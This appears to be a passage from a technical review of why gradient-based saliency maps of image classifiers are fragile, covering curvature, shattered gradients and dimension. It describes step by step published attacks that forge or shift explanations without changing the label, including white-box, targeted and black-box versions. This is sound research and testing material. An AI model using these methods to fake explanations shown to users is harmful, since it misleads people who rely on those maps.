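$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|_2 \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\;d_{\mathrm{geo}}(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\,C\;d_{\mathrm{geo}}(p,p_0).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature in absolute terms anywhere on the surface near $p$. The geodesic distance $d_{\mathrm{geo}}$ is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs that stays on the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The theorem requires the gradient to be longer than some minimum $c$ throughout the region, and the part of the surface in that region to be connected. It also requires the network to use softplus in place of ReLU:

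$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

Softplus is a smooth curve that comes closer to the ReLU as β increases. Dombrowski and colleagues also use a small β to make maps more stable.

Along the surface, the curvature equals the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient, up to sign, so a given Hessian turns a short gradient further than a long one. To prove the result, Dombrowski and colleagues bound the Hessian by β times a constant that depends on the weights, then divide by $c$ to bound the curvature. Finally, they add up how far the gradient turns along the shortest path.

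The curvature also explains why the one-unit map cannot change direction. The unit's score depends on $x$ only through $w^\top x$, so its surfaces of equal score are flat and have zero curvature. The Hessian may be large, but it acts only along the gradient, so it changes only the gradient's length.

For $\max(x_1,x_2) = 1$, the contour is an L shape with a corner at (1, 1). The two inputs in the example are 0.014 apart in a straight line but 0.02 apart along the contour, which goes through the corner. On a strongly curved surface the difference can be much larger, so Dombrowski and colleagues warn that two inputs can be close in straight-line distance and still have very different maps.

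Both arms of the L are flat, but at the corner the gradient turns by 90 degrees over zero distance, so the curvature there is infinite. An infinite bound excludes nothing, and a finite bound above 2 is also useless because two maps of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. The table illustrates this with the same two inputs after softplus replaces the ReLU of $x_1 - x_2$.

| β | Largest curvature | Bound on the change in the map | Actual change | Turn |
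|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 6° |
| 100 | 71 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 50° |
| 1,000 | 707 | 13 | 1.41 | 90° |

The bound is almost exact at β = 10, but at β = 1,000, where softplus is very close to a ReLU, it is 13 and no longer limits the change.

In a deep network, the version of the bound that uses β and $C$ is probably far too loose to give a useful limit, because the constant contains products of the norms of all the weight matrices. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of random weights with a variance of 2/1,000, a common way to initialise ReLU networks, has a norm of about 45, and the product of ten such norms is more than $10^{16}$. Ghorbani and colleagues derive a similar limit from the largest singular values of the weight matrices and call their calculation suggestive rather than conclusive, because such bounds are rarely tight. The theorem is more useful for showing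 that smoother activation functions, smaller weights and longer gradients would reduce the change.

An upper bound also cannot show that real networks have high curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues infer high curvature from the success of their attacks. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of a related surface, the boundary where two classes have equal scores. They used ResNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For each test image, they found a set of perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close, then compared its curvature in those directions with its curvature in random directions.

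The boundary bent much more sharply in the directions they had searched for. If surfaces of equal class score have the same structure, random noise would mostly move an image in directions where the surface is nearly flat, while an attacker could choose the few directions where it bends. That would explain much of the difference between the effects of random noise and those of an attack. But the measurement supports this explanation only indirectly, because a boundary depends on the difference between two class scores, while a saliency map usually depends on one.

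### Kinks and shattered gradients

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions. Within each region the same units are active, so the score is a linear function of the input and the gradient is constant. The Hessian is therefore zero inside every region and undefined on the edges, which makes $H\delta$, the estimated change in the gradient, zero for almost every input. The gradient changes only when a perturbation crosses an edge, where it jumps. The total change depends on how many units switch on or off along the way and how much each contributes. The Hessian formula still applies to a softplus network that closely approximates the ReLU network.

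Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) examined how depth affects these jumps in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They built networks with random weights, one input number, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With a single hidden layer, the gradient is a sum of the weights of the active units. As the input increases, units switch one at a time and each switch changes the sum by one small random weight, so neighbouring inputs have similar gradients. In a network of 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next, 0.016 away.

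Balduzzi and colleagues also proved that in a plain network of this kind, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers between the unit in question and the output. They call a pair of inputs typical if half the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is active. Different paths have uncorrelated random weights, so only paths active for both inputs produce correlation. Half of the units active for one input are also active for the other, so the share of common paths halves with every layer. After 10 layers the correlation is about 0.001, and after 24 it is about 0.00000006.

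This result does not apply directly to an image and a slightly noisy copy of it, because it assumes two inputs that share only half of their active units, and a small perturbation may switch only a few. The same way of counting paths gives a rough estimate for this case. If a share $q$ of the active units in each layer switches off, the correlation is about $(1-q)^L$. In a network of 50 layers, it would be about 0.6 if 1% of the active units in each layer switched off and 0.005 if 10% did. Depth can thus turn a small change in each layer into a large change in the gradient, but the size of the effect depends on how many units the perturbation switches.

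The effect can be slight if the perturbation is small enough. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that, with high probability, the gradient of a random convolutional network changes little within a small ball around an input. Both results can hold because this one concerns nearby inputs, while the other concerns inputs that activate quite different sets of units.

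How fast the correlation falls also depends on the architecture. Residual networks (ResNets) have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Balduzzi and colleagues showed that with skip connections and batch normalisation, which rescales the activations, the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a 100-layer ResNet in which each layer's output is multiplied by 0.1 before the input is added, their model predicts a correlation of 0.7 between the gradients at typical inputs, compared with almost zero for a plain network of the same depth. They found the same difference in convolutional networks of up to 50 layers, using images from CIFAR-10.

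Dombrowski and colleagues obtained comparable results on ResNet-18 and on VGG-16, which has no skip connections. If shattering were the main cause of unstable maps, the ResNet should have been much harder to attack. The comparison shows that skip connections alone do not protect a map, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from shattering, because both models were trained and the difference in shattering may be smaller at 16 to 18 layers than in very deep networks.

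The larger reason for caution is that Balduzzi and colleagues analyzed networks with random weights, and they expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. Sarpong and Commey list shattering among the failure modes of saliency maps as a known property of deep networks, without mentioning that the original result applies only before training.

### Dimension and training in practice

The way a network is trained can greatly change how stable its maps are. *SAM* (2020) compares ordinary image classifiers with robust ones, which have the same number of input dimensions but resist small changes designed to alter their predictions. Adding a large amount of random noise to the images changed the robust networks' gradient maps much less. The average Spearman correlation between their maps before and after the noise was about 36 times that of the ordinary networks. Since a correlation cannot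 exceed 1, the ordinary networks' average must have been below about 0.03, which is almost no correlation.

Training settings such as the learning rate can also make two networks with the same input size differ in the stability of their maps. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) link the stability of gradient maps to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. They prove that, up to a constant, this eigenvalue is on average no higher with a higher learning rate than with a lower one. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that training is close to convergence and that the loss is smooth. It also uses the Hessian of a class's log-probability instead of its raw score.

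Ghorbani and colleagues offer one piece of evidence about the effect of dimension. They attacked the maps of both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, and the CIFAR-10 maps were more robust, which they take as agreeing with their analysis. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input numbers. The square root of that is 55, compared with 388 for ImageNet. In the one-unit model with equally spread weights, an attack's advantage over random signs would therefore be one seventh as large for CIFAR-10 as for ImageNet.

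But the two experiments differed in other ways that could have produced the same result:

- **The network.** The ImageNet images went through SqueezeNet, which other researchers had designed and trained. For CIFAR-10, Ghorbani and colleagues trained their own network with six convolutional layers, which reached an accuracy of 73%. Networks with different depths, weights and training can have very different curvature.
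- **The measure.** They used the top 1,000 pixels for ImageNet and the top 100 for CIFAR-10. The overlap expected by chance is therefore about 2% on ImageNet but almost 10% on CIFAR-10. The shift of the centre of mass is also hard to compare, because a 32-pixel image leaves much less room for it to move.
- **The reference input.** Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT used the average image, pixel by pixel, as a reference for CIFAR-10, but a single average value per colour channel for ImageNet.

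Comparing the rank correlations of gradient maps avoids the last two problems, because the rank correlation does not depend on $k$ and the plain gradient needs no reference input. The networks still differ, though. Large images also differ from small ones in more than their number of independent features. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) notes that neighbouring pixels become more correlated as resolution increases, and that a higher resolution should intuitively make classification easier.

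Attacks can also succeed on small images with only 3,072 dimensions. Dombrowski and colleagues also manipulated layer-wise relevance propagation maps on CIFAR-10, using a VGG-16 network with an accuracy of about 92%. They did not measure whether this was harder than on ImageNet.

An experiment to isolate the effect of dimension would train the same architecture in the same way on the same pictures at several resolutions. It would need to measure top-k overlap on the same share of pixels each time and run the attacks under both a fixed ℓ∞ budget and a fixed ℓ2 budget. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* partly answers this question for attacks on predictions. At initialisation, vulnerability to small perturbations grows as $\sqrt{d}$ in common architectures. In the paper's experiments, the dependence on dimension persisted after training, but it weakened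 and eventually disappeared as regularisation got stronger.

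## Attacking a map to find its worst case

A map may change a great deal in only a few directions, and random noise is unlikely to hit them. A tester who wants to know the worst case has to search for it. Ghorbani and colleagues wrote this search as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(\Phi(x),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\;\text{ and }\;c(x+\delta)=c(x).$$

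Here $\Phi(x)$ is the map at $x$, $c(x)$ is the predicted class, and $D$ is any measure of how much two maps differ.

Nobody can find the worst-case perturbation exactly for a large network, so an attack returns the best one found in a limited search. If that perturbation changes the map a lot, the perturbed image proves that the map is unstable. If the change is small, a better search might still find a larger one, so the strength of the evidence for stability depends on how good the search was.

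### The iterative attack

Ghorbani and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, who can read the network's weights and compute its gradients. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of $D$ with respect to the image. Add a fixed amount α to every input number whose gradient is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
3. If a number is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.
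4. From all the images along the way, discard those that the network puts in a different class, and keep the one with the largest $D$.

The attack ran for 300 steps with α = 0.5. With a budget of ε = 8, an input value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after 16 steps, which leaves plenty of steps to reverse early changes. Each step moves every value by the same amount, however small its gradient. This suits the ℓ∞ norm, which limits each value separately, so changing one value by the full ε doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

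The attack does not use the predicted class until step 4, so nothing steers the search away from the boundary with another class. If every image the search produced crossed that boundary, the attack would return nothing. In the experiments, however, the attacks left the labels unchanged and did not significantly alter the network's confidence.

Because step 2 uses a gradient, $D$ has to change smoothly with the map. Top-k intersection does not, since it is a count that stays the same until a pixel enters or leaves the top group. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore used three other objectives, all computed on maps of absolute scores that sum to one:

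- **Top-k attack.** Reduce the total score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest in the original map. Because the map always sums to one, the score that these pixels lose has to reappear elsewhere.
- **Centre-of-mass attack.** Increase the distance between the map's balance point and its original position.
- **Region attack.** Increase the total score inside a region that the attacker has chosen.

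In the centre-of-mass attack, the gradient gives no useful direction at the original image, because the shift there is zero, its smallest possible value. Making a small random change to the image before the first step solves this. Any attack that tries to maximise the distance from the original map has the same problem.

On 512 ImageNet images, the top-k and centre-of-mass attacks reduced the top-1000 intersection and the rank correlation by similar amounts, but the centre-of-mass attack caused the most visible change. For the region attack, Ghorbani and colleagues give examples but no averages, because someone has to pick a meaningful region in each image. In one example, the network correctly recognised a trailer truck. A perturbation with ε = 8 moved the focus of the gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients maps to a cloud above the truck.

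### Why the attack needs a smoother network

A gradient map is a first derivative of the score, so the gradient of $D$ involves second derivatives, which are zero at almost every input of a ReLU network. Inside a linear region, the map's derivative therefore gives no information about where the region's nearest edge is.

A tester who overlooks this can get a very misleading result. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack never leaves the original image, and the map seems to be perfectly stable. With gradient × input the mistake is harder to spot. The derivative of $x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i$ with respect to $x_i$ is

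$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} + x_i\,\frac{\partial^2 S}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

Only the second term vanishes, so the image still changes and the attack seems to work, although it doesn't account for how the network's gradient will change.

Both Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues solve this by replacing every ReLU with softplus while they search for the perturbation. Softplus has a second derivative of

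$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta''(z) = \beta\,s\,(1-s),\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta z}}.$$

This is a bump centred on $z = 0$, with a height of β/4. It falls to half its height at a distance of about 1.76/β from the centre. At β = 10 that distance is 0.18, and many units are close enough to their kink to affect the search. At β = 100 it is 0.018, and far fewer units are close enough. A small β therefore lets more units affect the search, but it also makes the softplus network's maps less like those of the ReLU network under attack.

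Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results by raising β during the search, from 10 at the first step to 100 at the last:

$$\beta(t) = 10\cdot 10^{\,t/T},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total number. For DenseNet-121, another image classifier, they went from 30 to 300, because with smaller values the softplus maps did not resemble the ReLU maps. They describe the increase as helpful but not essential.

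Softplus only helps with the search. Both groups tested the finished images on the original ReLU network, whose stability is in question. A tester should also round the pixel values before this test, because an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255.

### Making the map match a target

The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks damage a map without controlling what replaces it. Dombrowski and colleagues instead choose the new map in advance. They change an image $x$ into $x_{\text{adv}}$ by gradient descent on the loss

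$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}})-h_{\text{target}}\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}})-g(x)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the map and $g$ is the network's vector of outputs for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second penalises changes in the output, and γ sets how much that matters. After each step they clamp the pixels so that the result remains a valid image.

In practice they multiplied the first term by $10^{11}$ and the second by $10^{6}$, which is equivalent to setting γ = $10^{-5}$. The first factor is so large because each map sums to one, so even large differences between maps become tiny when squared.

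They tested the attack on VGG-16 with 100 randomly selected ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods. Four were the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The other two were guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as the gradient passes back through each ReLU, and pattern attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns before backpropagation. For each run, they picked a second image at random and used its map as the target. The attack ran for 500 steps on integrated gradients and 1,500 on the other methods.

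For all six methods, the manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, and the images looked almost unchanged. In one example, a picture of a dog received the map of a cat. In another, the map displayed the sentence "this explanation was manipulated". The attack also worked on gradient maps from AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

No image changed class. The median change in the vector of class probabilities was around $10^{-3}$ for every method, so in a typical case no class's probability moved by much more than 0.001. Kiourti and colleagues object that two images can share a label while the network treats them quite differently, but that objection carries little weight when all the probabilities barely change.

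The loss does not limit the size of the perturbation. Ghorbani and colleagues fixed ε beforehand, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues measured afterwards how similar the images were. Their results show that small perturbations can produce a chosen map, but not how much the map could change at most within a given limit. To find that maximum, a tester would need to add the clipping step from the iterative attack.

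### Attacking without access to the network

People outside an organisation usually cannot read its model's weights. Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022) introduced an attack called AttaXAI in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. For each image submitted, it requires only the network's output for every class and the saliency map, so an attacker could use it against a service that shows users both.

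AttaXAI uses nearly the same loss as Dombrowski and colleagues but estimates its gradient by trial and error. It draws λ noisy copies $z_1,\dots,z_\lambda$ of the current image $\hat x$ from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, computes the loss $L$ for each, and combines them:

$$\nabla L \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} L(z_k)\,\frac{z_k-\hat x}{\sigma^2}.$$

Copies with a high loss get the most weight, so the sum tends to point towards higher loss and the attack moves the image in the opposite direction. It also adjusts σ as it runs. The method avoids the problem of the vanishing second derivative because the noisy copies lie in different linear regions and so have different maps. Comparing their losses therefore reveals changes that the derivative at a single point cannot.

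But the estimate is crude. Changing the input numbers of a 224 × 224 colour image one at a time would take 150,528 queries for a single gradient, and the whole AttaXAI attack was limited to 50,000. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues ran the attack on 100 random pairs of images for each combination of network, dataset and attribution method. They used VGG16 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, and VGG16 and MobileNet on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The label stayed the same in every case. In many runs, the distance to the target map stopped falling after about 25,000 queries.

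The example images show manipulated maps that look much like their targets, but the averages are harder to interpret. For VGG16 on ImageNet, the mean squared error between the manipulated map and its target fell from $1.2\times10^{-9}$ after 10,000 queries to $7.9\times10^{-10}$ after 50,000. Over the same queries, the average loss that measures the change to the image rose from 0.010 to 0.033, so the closer match came with a larger perturbation.

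An error this small does not show that the maps match. As an illustration, two unrelated maps that have 50,176 pixels, sum to one and have scores with a standard deviation equal to their mean would have an expected error of

$$2\times\left(\frac{1}{50{,}176}\right)^2\approx 7.9\times10^{-10}.$$

The average may also hide large differences between methods, because Vitrack Tamam and colleagues report errors of about $10^{-10}$ on this network for every method except guided backpropagation. They also say that a smaller distance did not always make an attack more convincing. Comparing the final error with the error between the two maps before the attack would show how much of the distance the attack closed.

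Later work makes it easier to attack maps without full access to the model. Pesce and Wei (2025), in *eXIAA*, also use only predictions and explanations but change the image in a single step. They report large changes in gradient maps, integrated gradients and a variant of DeepLIFT, for both ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) describes a targeted attack on maps from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The attacker has partial knowledge of the model.

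### Which methods are hardest to attack

Three research groups compared attribution methods under attack, and each found a different method hardest to change. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) made the most recent comparison in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, where they tested their own method, Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD).

| Comparison | Network | Methods | Hardest to change |
|---|---|---|---|
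| Ghorbani and colleagues | SqueezeNet; a small CIFAR-10 network | Gradient, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
| Vitrack Tamam and colleagues | VGG16, MobileNet | Gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT | Guided backpropagation |
| Vitrack Tamam and colleagues | Inception-v3 | The same five | Gradient × input, layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, with similar results |
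| Kim and colleagues | VGG16 | Gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, SRD | SRD |

In the 2017 experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues, integrated gradients was the hardest of three methods to attack, as measured by rank correlation, top-k intersection and the shift of the centre of mass. This may be partly because a point halfway along the path from the baseline to the image receives only half of the perturbation, and an attacker can change the factor $x_i - x'_i$ by at most ε. The method is still not safe from attack, since Dombrowski and colleagues could give its maps a chosen appearance.

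The gradient was the easiest to manipulate in every experiment by Vitrack Tamam and colleagues, although guided backpropagation was about as easy to manipulate on Inception-v3. They conclude that guided backpropagation is the most robust method, but their results support this only for VGG16 and MobileNet.

Mean squared error may overstate the robustness of guided backpropagation, because the error tends to be larger for maps that concentrate their scores on few pixels. If two maps each sum to one and highlight entirely different pixels, their squared distance is 2/50 = 0.04 when each spreads its score evenly over 50 pixels, but 2/10 = 0.2 when each uses only 10. Kim and colleagues measured how concentrated maps from VGG16 are, on a scale where higher values mean more concentrated. Guided backpropagation scored 0.71 and the gradient 0.49. An attack that fails equally on both methods could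 therefore leave a larger error for guided backpropagation and make it look more robust.

None of the three comparisons includes Grad-CAM. Sarpong and Commey list it among the methods that Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues successfully attacked, but neither group tested it. Sarpong and Commey also state that the change in the map can be arbitrarily large. That cannot be true of normalised maps, because the absolute differences between two non-negative maps that each sum to one add up to at most 2.

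### What the SRD comparison can show

SRD treats all the activations at one position in a layer as a single vector. To explain a vector $v_j$, it calculates how much each vector in the layer below contributed. If $\hat v_{i\to j}$ is the contribution from position $i$, its share is

$$\mu_{i\to j}=\frac{\hat v_{i\to j}^{\top}v_j}{\|v_j\|^2},$$

and the shares add up to one. Repeating this down to the pixels produces a separate map for each position in the last convolutional layer. The final map is a weighted sum of these, with weights that depend on the class and come from a calculation similar to Grad-CAM.

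Kim and colleagues attacked the maps of 100 random pairs of ImageNet images, using the loss and weights of Dombrowski and colleagues. They limited the change in each colour value to 8 out of 255 and stopped the search when the mean squared error between the images reached 0.001. Of the six methods, SRD had the highest structural similarity and the highest Pearson correlation between the manipulated and original maps.

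In this test, however, they set all the final weights to 1 so that the result would not depend on the method used to compute them. This isolates the new part of SRD but also removes everything that depends on the class, so the attacked map would be the same whether it was meant to explain a prediction of "goldfish" or "cat". The omitted weights rely on gradients, which an attacker may be able to manipulate, so the test provides little evidence of how stable the complete map would be.

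The attack settings may also have suited some methods better than others. Kim and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 throughout, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues had used 0.005 for integrated gradients and 0.0002 for layer-wise relevance propagation. The same learning rate can be too low for one method and too high for another, so a fairer test would tune the attack separately for each method and report the strongest result.

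Anyone with the network can check the manipulated images from a successful attack, so it matters little who reports one. How much a failed attack shows depends on how hard someone tried. A method's inventors know it well enough to attack it effectively, but they have little reason to keep trying once the result looks good. Ghorbani and colleagues had no method of their own in their comparison, which removes one reason to doubt their ranking, but a better attack could still change it. Kim and colleagues showed that maps from a simplified form of SRD changed less than those from five other methods under one attack. A stronger claim would require other researchers to try an attack designed for the complete method and fail.

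### Signs of a weak attack

A low number of steps is the easiest weakness to spot. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, used the top-k and region attacks and the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, and treated the results as a proxy for the worst case. They ran each attack for 10 steps, whereas in the original ImageNet experiments Ghorbani and colleagues had used 300 and Dombrowski and colleagues up to 4,000. Carbone and colleagues used smaller networks and images, so fewer steps might be enough, but that would need checking. They were comparing single networks with averages over many networks, and if the averages need more steps to attack, stopping after 10 would make them look more stable than they are.

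The step size also matters. Carbone and colleagues used α = 0.5 for the top-k and region attacks, the same number Ghorbani and colleagues used. If their pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and the limit was 0.2, as in their attacks on predictions, one step would be longer than the permitted range of 0.4. Each step would then push every pixel that moved to one end of its range, and the attack could never reach the values in between.

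A tester can check whether an attack used too few steps by doubling the number and seeing whether the map changes more. If it does, the first result was not the worst case. A plateau is more reassuring, but the search may just be stuck.

Vanishing gradients can cause such a plateau from the first step. To check for this, the tester should count the zero entries in the gradient of $D$. An attack probably has a fault if it does no better than the best of a few hundred draws of random-sign noise of the same size. The result should also never get weaker as the budget ε grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. If it does get weaker, the search at the larger budget missed a stronger perturbation.

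Starting the search only from the original image can also miss the worst case, because gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum when a different start would lead to a larger change. The tester can start from several random points within the budget and keep the largest change for each image, since averaging over the starts would hide the worst case. For a targeted attack, it also helps to try several target maps, because a single random target may be unusually hard to reach.

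Finally, the attack may optimise a distance other than the one that matters. Kim and colleagues measured how far each map had moved from the original, but their attack minimised the distance to a target. A map can be hard to turn into a particular target but easy to change in other ways. Similarly, a top-k attack can replace all the highest-scoring pixels with their neighbours and leave the heatmap looking much the same. If a doctor will use the map to choose a biopsy site, the attack should try to move the highlighted area. If an analyst will read off the five most important entries in a patient's record, the attack should try to push those entries out of the top five.

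## How explanation attacks relate to adversarial examples

An explanation attack borrows most of its machinery from prediction attacks. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every input number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss $L$, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

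Later prediction attacks take many smaller steps and bring back to the limit any value that exceeds it. The iterative attack of Ghorbani and colleagues does the same, but uses the distance between two maps, $D$, in place of $L$. Both kinds of attack use changes too small to notice, and can become stronger by combining them across many input numbers.

A prediction attack exploits the gradient of the network's output, so it works directly on a ReLU network. An explanation attack exploits how that gradient changes, so it needs a smoothed copy of the network.

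Ghorbani and colleagues warn that explanation attacks might be especially hard to detect, because the label is still right and nobody has a correct saliency map for comparison. A successful prediction attack, by contrast, produces a wrong label, which anyone who knows the right one can spot.

### Fragile labels and fragile maps

In a linear model with the score $S = w^\top x$, an attack can change the label but not the gradient map. Changing each input feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which can be enough to change the label. The gradient map stays the same because the gradient is $w$ at every input. Other maps of the same model, such as gradient × input, are slightly less robust. Gradient × input gives feature $i$ the attribution $w_i x_i$, which an attacker can change by up to $\varepsilon|w_i|$.

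A saliency map can also change while the label stays the same, so stability in one doesn't imply stability in the other. Suppose a classifier assigns an input to class A whenever $\max(x_1,x_2)$ exceeds 0.5. Moving from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) turns the gradient by 90 degrees, but the output is 1.00 at both points, far from the threshold.

Both weaknesses can also occur at the same input, in different directions. For example, the score $S = x_1 + 5x_2^2$ has gradient (1, 0) at the point (0, 0).

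| Change to the input | New score | New gradient | Turn of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 in $x_1$ | 0.10 | (1, 0) | 0° |
| +0.1 in $x_2$ | 0.05 | (1, 1) | 45° |
| −0.05 in $x_1$, +0.1 in $x_2$ | 0 | (1, 1) | 45° |

The first change raises the score the most and leaves the map alone. The last one turns the map by 45 degrees at no cost to the score. In general, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, and the score by about

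$$\nabla S^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

Suppose the perturbation $\delta$ has length $r$, is perpendicular to the gradient, and lies along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. The gradient then changes by $\lambda r$, while the score changes by only $\lambda r^2/2$. Halving $r$ therefore halves the change in the map but cuts the change in the score to a quarter.

How easily an attacker can change the map alone depends on the angle between the gradient and the direction in which the gradient changes fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that in a model with a single unit with weight vector w, sign(w) is the best direction for attacking both the map and the prediction, so nobody can disturb the explanation without also disturbing the prediction. In a model with one hidden layer of several units whose weight vectors are perpendicular, the gradient is a mixture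 of all the weight vectors, but the map is most sensitive along just one of them. If 100 such units contributed equally, the angle would be about 84 degrees.

Ghorbani and colleagues measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on their own small network. They report the result as a histogram, without an average, and conclude that the two directions are generally orthogonal. That would explain how their attacks could change a map so much without changing the label.

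However, two random directions would usually be nearly perpendicular too. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input numbers, and in that many dimensions about 95% of pairs of random directions are within 2 degrees of a right angle. The histogram is therefore evidence that the two fragile directions are unrelated, not that something in the network makes them perpendicular. It also covers only one class's score, and a label can change because another class's score rises.

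### Whether more dimensions make predictions easier to attack

Goodfellow and colleagues traced adversarial examples to a property that even linear models have when their inputs have many dimensions. If the weight vector $w$ has length 1 and all its entries have the same absolute value, an attack that changes each pixel value by ε = 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the score by $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. The score moves by 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

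This calculation assumes that the length of $w$ stays fixed as the image grows, but it need not. Suppose someone enlarges a 32-pixel image to 224 pixels by repeating each pixel in a 7 × 7 block, and divides each weight by 49. Every picture's score and the sum of the absolute weights stay the same, so the attack still moves the score by 1.7, even though the image has 49 times as many inputs. The effect of image size therefore depends on how the weights scale with it, which depends on how people initialise and train the network.

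According to *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, the growth with $\sqrt d$ that common architectures show at initialisation persists after both ordinary and robust training, though stronger regularisation weakens it. Paiton and colleagues consider their measurements consistent with dimension playing a role. They needed much larger perturbations to fool networks on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, than on CIFAR-10. But digits are also simpler than photographs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

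Results for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture show how much the training method matters when the dimension is fixed. One network was trained normally and the other adversarially, using inputs perturbed at each step to raise the loss.

| ℓ2 length of the perturbation | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% |
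| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 0% | 36.3% |

Both networks receive 3,072 numbers. High dimension may make vulnerability more likely, but it cannot account for the difference between 0% and 65%.

### Curved boundaries and vulnerable predictions

Paiton and colleagues also compared the shape of the decision boundary in the two networks. The boundary between a correct class $i$ and another class $j$ is the surface where the difference between their scores, $F = f_i - f_j$, is zero. They searched for nearby boundary points in ten perpendicular directions from each of 50 test images and measured the principal curvatures at those points. The networks used a smooth activation function so that second derivatives existed.

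Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the images and made it flatter. The flattening was greater in the directions they had searched for than in random directions. Changing the architecture made much less difference than changing the training. From these comparisons, they report that curvature correlates positively with vulnerability to prediction attacks.

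That correlation does not show that curvature causes the vulnerability. Adversarial training changed both the curvature and the distance to the boundary, and the experiment has no network in which only one of them changed. A linear model can be easy to attack even though its boundary is flat, because the boundary can lie close to the input.

For saliency maps, the link to curvature is more direct. The gradient of $F$ is itself a saliency map that scores each pixel's effect on the choice of class $i$ over class $j$. The boundary's curvature is the rate at which this map's direction changes along the boundary, so the map is more stable where the boundary is flatter. But the images themselves lie some distance from the boundary, and the curvature near them may be different.

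Moving the boundary away from the image could even help someone who attacks the map, because an explanation attack has to keep the label and can't use perturbations that cross the boundary. In the network with ordinary training, Paiton and colleagues found a boundary close to the image in at least 50 perpendicular directions. When training pushes these boundaries back, more of the perturbations within the size limit keep the label. The map becomes harder to change only if the flattening outweighs this increase in usable perturbations.

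### Why adversarially trained networks have cleaner maps

Gradient maps of adversarially trained networks look less noisy and seem to follow the object more closely. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022), Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues checked this impression by comparing ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five architectures on 2,000 ImageNet images. They tested whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a human-drawn box around the object, and whether a box computed from the map matched the human-drawn one. Adversarial training significantly improved the results for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP. It made no significant difference for Grad-CAM or for methods that cover or blur parts of the image.

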